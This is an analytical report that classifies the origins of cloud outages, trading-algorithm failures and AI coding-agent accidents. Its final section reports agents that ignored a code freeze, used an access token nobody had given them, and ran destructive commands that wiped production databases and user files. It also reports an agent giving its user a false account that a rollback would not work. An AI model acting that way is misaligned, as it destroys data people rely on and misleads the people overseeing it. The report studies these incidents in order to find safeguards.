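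A blank value also caused a six-hour failure in February 2026 at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). A clean-up job was supposed to remove unused blocks of customers' internet addresses. It treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block, and withdrew about 1,100 of them, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it.

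### Companies that crashed their own software

Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 began when a company sent its software data that the software could not handle.

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so a crash there brings down the whole computer. The company regularly sends the software new patterns to look for, each based on a template with a fixed number of fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a template introduced in February 2024. The template defined 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with.

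Nobody noticed the missing value for five months, because the tests and the first real patterns all had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never looked for the value. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July as part of regular operations. One of the new patterns required a particular value in field 21, so the program looked for the missing value, read past the end of its list and crashed.

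A checking tool had examined the new patterns before release, but it was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. It compared the patterns with the definition without running them in the program. About 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike corrected the count, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It also began releasing updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Staged release would have limited the number of computers that crashed, though it would not have removed the fault.

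Google's outage of 12 June 2025 had a similar history. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces the company's full incident report. The failure was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May Google added a new quota check whose code could not handle a blank field. Google released the check region by region, but the new code ran only if a policy used it, and no policy yet did.

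Two weeks later, somebody entered a policy with unintended blank fields. Google copies policy data around the world within seconds, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within forty minutes. Recovery in one large region took up to two hours and forty minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they read from.

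The blank fields were also a goal specification fault, because a quota policy sets the limits within which the system may serve a request. Correcting either the policy or the code would have prevented the outage. The code error came first, so it counts as the first fault and the policy as the trigger. Among other remedies, Google promised to spread data gradually, keep new features off by default, and let requests through if a quota check fails.

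Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a database query. The company scores each visit to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program (Cloudflare, 2025). The scoring model needs a file listing the traits to consider, which a query rebuilds every five minutes. The query requested the columns of a table without specifying the database. This had worked because only one database was visible to the account running the query. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions, a second database became visible, and the query began to return duplicates.

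The scoring software reserved memory for at most 200 traits. This limit kept memory use under control, but the programmers had not provided for a file that exceeded it. When the new file did, the program that handles visitors' traffic crashed, and the traffic stopped. Cloudflare was using about 60 traits, and it does not explain how a file that roughly doubled in size exceeded 200 traits.

The permissions change took effect gradually, so some rebuilds of the file were good and others bad. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence. By 13:37, about two hours after the first errors, staff were confident that the file was to blame, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own configuration files as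 strictly as it checks user input, and to build more switches that turn a feature off worldwide.

All three crashes happened in software that decides whether activity looks hostile, whether a request is within its quota, or whether a visitor is a bot. Under the earlier convention, a bug in a component that makes decisions is a planning fault because it produces a wrong choice. These programs stopped before choosing anything, so execution seems the better label, though classifying strictly by location would make all three planning faults.

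In Cloudflare's outage, the same oversized file caused an execution failure in the newer version of the program, which crashed, and a planning failure in the older version, which some customers still used. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned real people away.

### Two outages of 2026

Google's data centres in London lost part of their power on 20 October 2026. Haranas lists Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among the businesses affected. Google Cloud (2026) has published a long report on the outage, which is the only one of the nine that clearly began with a planning fault.

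The building had two mains feeds, A and B. It also had diesel generators in reserve and batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes while the generators started. A test on 14 October had revealed a problem, and staff had disconnected feed B for repairs by opening its circuit breaker. On the morning of 20 October, an underground cable failed outside the site and cut off feed A.

The generators should have started, but the controller never sent the command. Its sensors measured the voltage on the supplier's side of the breakers, where feed B was still live even though its open breaker kept power from reaching the building. The controller did not check whether the breaker was open, so it treated the supply as healthy. A backup controller used the same logic and sensors and made the same mistake.

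The sensor behind the fridge in the burst-pipe example failed in much the same way, because it accurately measured the wrong place.

Staff then tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same reading. They made the transfer by another route, but the batteries had run out by then. Power returned to the computer halls after about an hour and twenty minutes. Storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed careful recovery, so the disruption lasted just over six hours. It also spread to neighbouring data centres that still had power, because displaced work overloaded them.

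Google Cloud calls the cause a misconfiguration and also mentions a design flaw in the voltage sensing. Both explain how the fault got into the controller. At run time, the controller made the wrong decision about whether to start the generators. Google has reconfigured the controller to check the breakers as well as the voltage, and is looking for the same mistake at similar sites. On-site staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift, including starting the generators by hand.

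Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 was larger, disrupting email, Teams and many other services. Haranas cites Microsoft resellers as saying it lasted more than 24 hours. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a latent defect in a Windows configuration that its Exchange Online email service used but standard Windows did not. Under heavy load, the defect made the gateway servers stop responding.

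The load was higher that day because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect. So the first fault was the defect, which was a fault in execution, and the three conditions together triggered the outage. As servers dropped out, the service automatically redistributed traffic, which probably put more strain on the remaining servers.

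### The nine outages side by side

The last column uses the operators' own remedies where they bear on the point. The rest is inference.

| Outage | First fault (run-time stage) | Trigger | What let it grow | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS S3, February 2017 | Wrong input to a command (goal specification) | The same command | Slow restart of subsystems that had run for years | A minimum capacity that the tool enforces |
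| Facebook, October 2021 | Maintenance command, details unpublished (goal specification or execution) | The same command | DNS servers withdrew their own routes | A working audit tool |
| UniSuper, May 2024 | Blank parameter with a hidden default (goal specification) | End of the one-year term | No notice before deletion | A warning before any deletion |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 20 values for 21 fields (execution) | First pattern to use field 21 | No staged release | A test with a real value in field 21 |
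| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Code that could not handle blank fields (execution) | Policy with blank fields | Worldwide copying in seconds, then simultaneous restarts | A trial of the new check in one region |
| AWS, October 2025 | Age check made only once (execution) | Delay in one Enactor | Expired leases, then false health checks | A second check just before each update |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Query that did not name its database (execution, or planning in the older version) | Permissions change | Worldwide distribution and a mistaken search for an attacker | A size check that falls back to the last good file |
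| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Controller ignored the breaker's position (planning) | Cable fault while feed B was disconnected | Displaced work overloaded nearby data centres | A power-cut test with one breaker open |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Windows defect in one configuration (execution) | Maintenance, extra traffic and peak use together | Automatic redistribution of traffic | A load test of that configuration |

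### Does conventional automation fail mostly in execution?

Five of the nine outages in the table count as execution failures, but three of those five are the crashes in decision-making software. If those three count as planning failures instead, execution drops to two and planning rises to four. The table is therefore only weak evidence that conventional automation fails mostly in execution, which engineers might expect because it follows fixed rules and has little freedom to choose badly.

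These nine outages are also not a fair sample, because they are famous and their operators explained them in public. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant effects, and its list has 18 entries since 2011. Smaller failures might have different origins. Large failures can also go unexplained. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) collected nine disruptions from one week in November 2026, including Microsoft's, and could find nothing about how the failures at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott had happened.

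A published report may also leave unclear whether a failure started in the plan or the execution. When fibre maintenance in Oregon cut network capacity in August 2026, Google Cloud (2026) reported that automatic rerouting "failed to properly redistribute traffic". The software may have chosen bad routes, or it may have chosen good ones and been unable to apply them.

Even a reliable count showing few planning faults would be weak evidence that automated planning is safe, because conventional automation does little planning. People make most of the choices beforehand and write them into the software as rules. An AWS engineer, for example, decided that one age check per plan was enough. That was poor planning by a person, but it reached the running system as a flaw in how the Enactor worked. Judging the safety of automated planning would require knowing how many decisions these systems make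 and how many are wrong, and the operators' reports don't include those figures.

Several of the decisions these systems did make went wrong in a similar way, because a simple rule used an indirect signal that is normally reliable. AWS's software took a failed health check to mean a broken machine, and Facebook's DNS servers withdrew because they could not reach the data centres. In London, voltage on the line was taken to mean that the building had power. Such rules can work for years but tend to fail in unusual conditions, which are common during an outage. That may be why the wrong decisions at AWS and Facebook came during outages that had started elsewhere. A count of first faults leaves these decisions out, although the false health checks at AWS kept disrupting customers for hours after the database had recovered.

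## Where did trading algorithm incidents start?

Trading mistakes are harder to undo than most cloud failures, because another firm is on the other side of every trade. Financial regulators can demand a firm's records, so some of the fullest accounts of trading failures come from regulators.

Two of four well-known incidents, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Everbright Securities in 2013, began in execution. Citigroup's in 2022 began in goal specification, with a wrong input. The Flash Crash of 2010 probably also began in goal specification, but people who have studied the trading records still disagree about its cause. Regulators did not use these labels, so the classifications are again interpretations of their findings.

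### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The best account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

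The trouble was in a program called SMARS, which routed orders to exchanges. A customer's order reached SMARS as a "parent" order, and SMARS sent out one or more smaller "child" orders until the parent was filled. The failure took nine years to develop:

1. SMARS had an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
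2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
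4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight SMARS servers in stages. A technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parents that were already full.

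Only 212 parent orders went through the faulty code, but they produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

Knight had a chance to stop this before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 open, orders for early trading caused an internal system to send a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

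Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system was still sending out orders. In one attempt to fix it, they went back to the previous version, a common response to a bad update, on the seven servers where the new code was working properly. But incoming orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg in the old code, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

### Why Knight's failure counts as execution

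Knight's goal was sound, since it wanted only to fill its customers' orders. The decisions to trade were also sound, because the customers had chosen the shares and the quantities. The failure started in the execution, when SMARS repeated an action it had already completed.

Execution seems a better label for this fault than planning, because SMARS existed to carry out other people's decisions and the information it lacked concerned its own progress. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached SMARS. The case for planning is that SMARS had some choice in how to split up an order, and a decision made on bad information counts as planning under the convention adopted earlier.

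The first fault is also open to argument. Leaving Power Peg on the servers in 2003 was unwise but deliberate. The first unintended change came in 2005, when engineers disabled the counter without realising it. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have started on the eighth server but stopped after filling each order. Failing to update the eighth server in 2012 was a second fault. Both faults were necessary for the disaster, which the flagged orders triggered on 1 August.

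On the lifecycle scale, both faults arose from later changes to a working system. Knight did not test the old function after altering it or check that the new code was on every server. In HSE's scheme, both faults would fall under changes after commissioning, the second-largest group in that count.

Several safeguards could have contained the failure. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders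 for the opening auction that were received before the opening, and all 212 were orders of this type.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent the market quotes that lost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem without considering what else might send out bad orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of market access.

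### Everbright's repeated orders

A similar failure hit the Shanghai stock market a year later. On 16 August 2013 a desk at Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, was buying the basket of shares behind an exchange-traded fund. Some of the orders had not gone through, so a trader used a function meant to resubmit them. China's securities regulator found that the function generated about 26,000 unintended orders within two seconds. A second flaw let these orders bypass a check on available funds.

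Everbright sent orders worth 23.4 billion yuan to the exchange and bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares before it could stop. The main Shanghai index jumped more than 5% within minutes. Everbright then sold index futures and fund units to limit its losses before telling the public about the error, and the regulator punished it for insider trading.

The trader reasonably asked to buy the missing shares, and the software carried out the request incorrectly. That makes the incident an execution fault, although this classification is less certain than Knight's because the faulty function also worked out which orders to send. Someone who considers that a decision could call it a planning fault.

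### A basket worth $444 billion

Citigroup's failure began with a typing error. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for its quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

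According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader checked the size of the order before sending it. The screen had a field that multiplied the quantity by the latest index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used a default price of minus one and the field displayed minus 58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

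The next screen listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all at once. A last confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Only a tiny part of the order was ever traded, because other controls removed most of it:

| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
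|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended others after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that nothing had suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Some of this was luck. The trading system rejected the seven orders because data were missing or the markets were closed for the holiday. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that sells in small slices over the whole day, so the orders that weren't suspended reached the market slowly. The trader cancelled everything 14 minutes after entering the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the basket. The bank lost $48 million. Within five minutes, an index of European shares excluding Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The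 FCA says only that the trades "coincided" with the fall, but the sale was so sudden and broad that it seems very likely to have caused much of it.

Citigroup had not extended its most useful control, a hard block on the total value of a basket, to London. Its New York desk had had one since 2013. The FCA found that New York's block, which was set at $4 billion in 2022, would have cancelled the whole basket. Another control, which suspended trading in a share whose price moved too far, had become too loose. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in the volatile markets of March 2020 and never reviewed it, and the control caught eight orders.

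The people monitoring the trades did not catch the problem in time either. The team that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not act on them. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and phoning other desks to find out why it was falling. A separate team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

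A person mistakenly gave the software a wrong parameter, as in the AWS storage outage of 2017, so this incident also counts as a fault in goal specification. The failed price feed is better treated as a broken safeguard than as the first fault, because the order was already wrong when the trader looked at the screen.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, likewise calls the trader's input mistake the "immediate cause" in its *Final Notice* (2024). But the notice puts much more weight on the state of Citigroup's controls, which the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had never followed an order through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

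### A selling program without a price limit

The Citigroup trader entered a number into the software by mistake, whereas the software in the Flash Crash appears to have followed instructions that somebody chose deliberately.

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traces the crash to one large sale of futures. The market was already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect its large shareholdings against a fall in prices. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index, and the 75,000 were worth about $4.1 billion.

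The fund group used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If frightened traders push the volume up to 60,000, it tries to sell 5,400, even though the price is falling. The rule works well when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the trading was between high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within moments and seldom hold on to anything. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all the trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Those trades counted towards the volume but did little to absorb the sale.

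The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. Other traders had bought futures and sold shares against them, which carried the fall into the stock market. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the fall. Many individual stocks and funds fell further before they recovered, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

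If this account is right, the first fault was in the goal specification. Nothing suggests that the program broke down or miscalculated. The people who set it up specified how fast it should sell but not a price at which it should stop. Calling this the first fault is still open to question, because a first fault has to be a departure from what somebody intended. The fund group did intend to sell 75,000 contracts, and it may have accepted a poor price in return for speed. It seems very unlikely that it wanted to sell into a market with almost no buyers, but that is an inference about its intentions.

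### The dispute over the Flash Crash

The day after the staff report came out, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The fund group accounted for less than 5% of sales during the last three and a half minutes of the fall, when prices dropped most steeply. It made more than half of its sales while the market was rising again.

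The program's low share of trading during the steepest fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because its target was 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. A share below 5% may therefore partly reflect the program's rule as trading sped up.

A better argument is that the program sold about 40,000 contracts after the low point, more than it had sold on the way down, and prices rose anyway. So the program could not have caused the crash by itself. The crash also required a shortage of buyers, which is broadly what the regulators' staff had described. CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but nobody seems to dispute these figures.

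In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined another possible cause, high-frequency traders. Using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, they sorted the accounts by how they traded on the three ordinary days and compared this with their behaviour on the day of the crash. The relation between holdings and price movements changed for slower market makers when prices fell, but not for high-frequency traders.

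They also found that all these intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the fund group was selling 75,000. This fits the view that the sale was too big for the traders who normally stand between buyers and sellers. The high-frequency traders may still have contributed. In a summary published by the LSE, the researchers say that these firms, unlike traditional market makers, buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall. This could be harmless on an ordinary day but make things worse in a market with few buyers.

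The study isn't fully independent of the official account. Kyle and Tuzun had worked for the CFTC as contractors and the other authors as employees, and the staff report drew on an early version of the study's analysis.

Researchers disagree even about how the program sold. A sell order that accepts the best price on offer can push the market down at once, while one that waits for a buyer at a set price puts less direct pressure on it. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data firm Nanex argued that the fund group's program used only orders that waited for buyers, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that it used equal numbers of both kinds. If Nanex were right, it would be harder to explain how the program drove prices down so fast.

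Other economists have tried to explain how a sale of this size could have moved prices so far. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen propose that the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line broke down, leaving the seller to rely on the buyers in one market. They call their evidence suggestive. Kyle and Obizhaeva write in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) that nobody has had a compelling quantitative explanation of why apparently small sales can precede such large falls, and they try to provide one. So we can't tell how much damage the sale could do just from its 1.3% share of the day's volume.

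In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that other traders see a false picture of supply or demand. When the charges became public, CME Group (2015) repeated its conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash, but offered to look at any new information.

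Sarao signed the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* in November 2016, admitting one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. Fortune (2016) reported that he agreed to give up $12.9 million of illegal profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he received no prison term at his sentencing in January 2020, where the authorities still maintained that his false orders had helped start the crash.

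Sarao's guilty plea is good evidence that he manipulated the market but poor evidence of how much the manipulation mattered on 6 May, because no court had to decide whether the crash would have happened without it. If the crash depended on his false orders, it started with an attack from outside. Treating those orders as real supply would then be a planning fault in the trading programs.

The official account remains the most plausible. A large automatic sale with no price limit did take place, and the market could not absorb it. But the "goal specification" classification is much less certain here than "execution" is for Knight, because it depends on a disputed account of the cause and on a guess about what the seller wanted.

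### What four cases can support

| Incident | First fault (run-time stage) | Trigger | What let it grow | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Selling program with no price or time limit (goal specification, disputed) | Start of the sale in a thin market | Rapid resale between intermediaries, and selling that spread to shares | A price limit in the program, or an earlier pause in trading |
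| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Counter moved in 2005 without a retest (execution) | Flagged orders on the server that lacked the new code | No automatic stop, and a repair that spread the fault | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Everbright, August 2013 | Faulty function for resubmitting orders (execution) | A trader's use of that function | A failed check on available money | A working check on available money |
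| Citigroup, May 2022 | Value typed in the quantity field (goal specification) | The same entry | Warnings that the trader could override, and alerts that nobody acted on | A hard limit on the basket's total value |

Two failures in execution and two in goal specification are too few to show which kind is more common in trading, but either kind can cost a firm tens or hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour.

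None of the four clearly started in planning, but famous cases may be unrepresentative, and a fuller record of small losses might show quite a different pattern. The regulators' reports on Knight and Citigroup also mention smaller incidents that would otherwise have attracted little notice. Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 was a planning failure under the convention for false readings, because its software chose prices using data left over from a test. In May 2018, Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same block of shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase with no limit on the price but did not see the rejected sale in time, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

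The four cases also differ in what a computer could have used to detect the error. Knight's system already had the correct number of shares from its customers' orders, so comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the fault almost immediately. At Citigroup, only the trader knew that the correct figure was $58 million. Software could not compare the order with what the trader meant, but it could reject a total that no trader on that desk would plausibly want. Neither check would have helped in the Flash Crash, because the program sold the 75,000 contracts it was set to sell. Stopping it would have required a rule about the state of the market, such as a lowest acceptable price, which someone would have had to think of before the sale began.

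## Where do accidents with AI agents in ordinary use start?

AI agents work out their own steps towards a goal, so they have far more opportunities to choose badly than trading programs do. Of four well-documented accidents in 2025 and 2026, three probably began in planning and one in execution. In all four, an agent deleted data that its user wanted to keep, and no attacker was involved.

Larger collections of incidents also suggest that accidents start in planning, though partly because of how researchers selected and labelled the cases. The evidence on single accidents is thinner than it was for trading, and comes from the press, the owners of the lost data and the companies that supplied the tools rather than from a regulator.

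### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The first fault was the agent's decision to run commands during the freeze. This was a planning fault, because the instruction was clear and a competent person would have followed it. By the agent's account, the trigger was a database query that came back empty. That account may be unreliable, because the agent also told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data by hand.

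The fault could do so much damage because an agent doing development work had access to the production database, which real users depend on. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had begun to separate development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Masad also promised a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

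Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the accident offline to test whether the shared database caused it. In the first version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in the database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the second version, the tests use a temporary database and everything else is the same. Five current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

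The experiment is good evidence that separating the databases works, but weaker evidence about why the original agent ignored the freeze. Running tests is a routine step that an agent might not recognise as a change to the database, whereas Replit's agent admitted to running commands without permission.

### A token for the wrong job

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, which it kept with the hosting company Railway. The agent responsible was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

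1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway.
2. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token turned out to work for everything in the account. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's software obeyed without asking for confirmation.
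4. The volume held the production database. The backups stored with it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. According to Abdelwahab in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company later recovered the rest of the data.

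Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, and possibly nobody had explicitly told it not to. The agent later quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands, but that rule was about git, a program that tracks versions of code. A competent engineer would hardly have needed an explicit instruction, so under the convention adopted earlier this is a planning fault. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, it also had a wrong belief about the target.

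The token makes this classification less certain. Crane meant it for domains only, so its wider powers already departed from what Crane intended before the agent made its decision. A narrower token would also have prevented the deletion. Under a strict reading of the definition, the token's wider powers were therefore the first fault. It still seems better to count the token as a failed safeguard, because it did not set the agent's task and nobody had given it to the agent to use.

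Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway had also delayed deletions by 48 hours for people using its dashboard, but not for programs using its API. Railway announced the same delay for both in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

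### Two state files

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. In February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as nonexistent.

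Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, explains how that list came to be wrong twice in one evening:

1. Claude advised keeping the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list to go by, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and stopped it.
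3. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets.
4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live resources of the course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent decided that Terraform's "destroy" command would be cleaner than removing the duplicates another way. The command deleted everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups.

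AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Terraform's command worked as intended. The agent was wrong about what was on the list, so this was a planning fault under the convention for false readings. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. With the state file in place, there would have been no duplicates to delete. But Grigorev caught that mistake before it did serious harm, and the deletion needed a second one, the swapped file. Whichever mistake counts as the start, the software was acting on false information about what existed, so the fault was in planning.

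Grigorev accepts the blame, mainly for letting an agent run Terraform commands that a person should have reviewed. Agents no longer run them. Grigorev has also protected the database against deletion, and every night an automatic job restores a backup to check that it works.

### A deleted home folder

On 10 July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files on a Mac while OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, was doing a clean-up task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent reviewing the work got the value of "$HOME" wrong and ran a command to delete the whole home folder. Shumer stopped it partway through.

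The variable $HOME stands for the folder where a user keeps documents, photographs and settings. A program can temporarily point it at an empty folder to keep its own files separate from the user's. If the program later deletes "the folder called $HOME" when the variable refers to the user's own folder, it deletes the user's files.

OpenAI investigated a handful of similar reports. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI says that the deletions mostly happened when the model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake. He adds that most happened in full-access mode, without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode.

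If OpenAI's explanation fits Shumer's case, the agent had a sensible intention, to remove a temporary folder, but issued a command that did something else. Reason would call that a slip, so execution is the better label, but only narrowly. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, did what the agent wrote. If the agent believed that the path in its command was the temporary folder, the fault was a false belief and belongs in planning. The published accounts don't establish whether the fault was a slip or a false belief.

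Another GPT-5.6 Sol accident from the same month is easier to classify. The developer Bruno Lemos lost the contents of a production database when the agent, in its own words quoted by eWeek, "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". These tests are designed to clear the database. The agent ran the right command against the wrong database, which is a planning fault like the one at DataTalks.Club.

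The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI believes the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode. The company planned extra safeguards and new documentation to steer users towards safer modes.

| Accident | First fault (run-time stage) | Trigger | What let it grow | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent ran commands during a freeze (planning) | Empty query results, by the agent's account | Access to the production database from development work | A freeze that software enforces |
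| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Missing state file, then a swapped one (planning) | Terraform's "destroy" command | Two sites in one setup, and backups deleted with the database | A person reading the list of planned deletions |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Decision to delete a volume on a guess (planning, less certain) | Credential mismatch | Account-wide token, and immediate deletion | A token limited to domains |
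| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Command that pointed to the real home folder (execution, narrowly) | Clean-up task | Full access without a sandbox | A sandbox, or a block on deleting the home folder |

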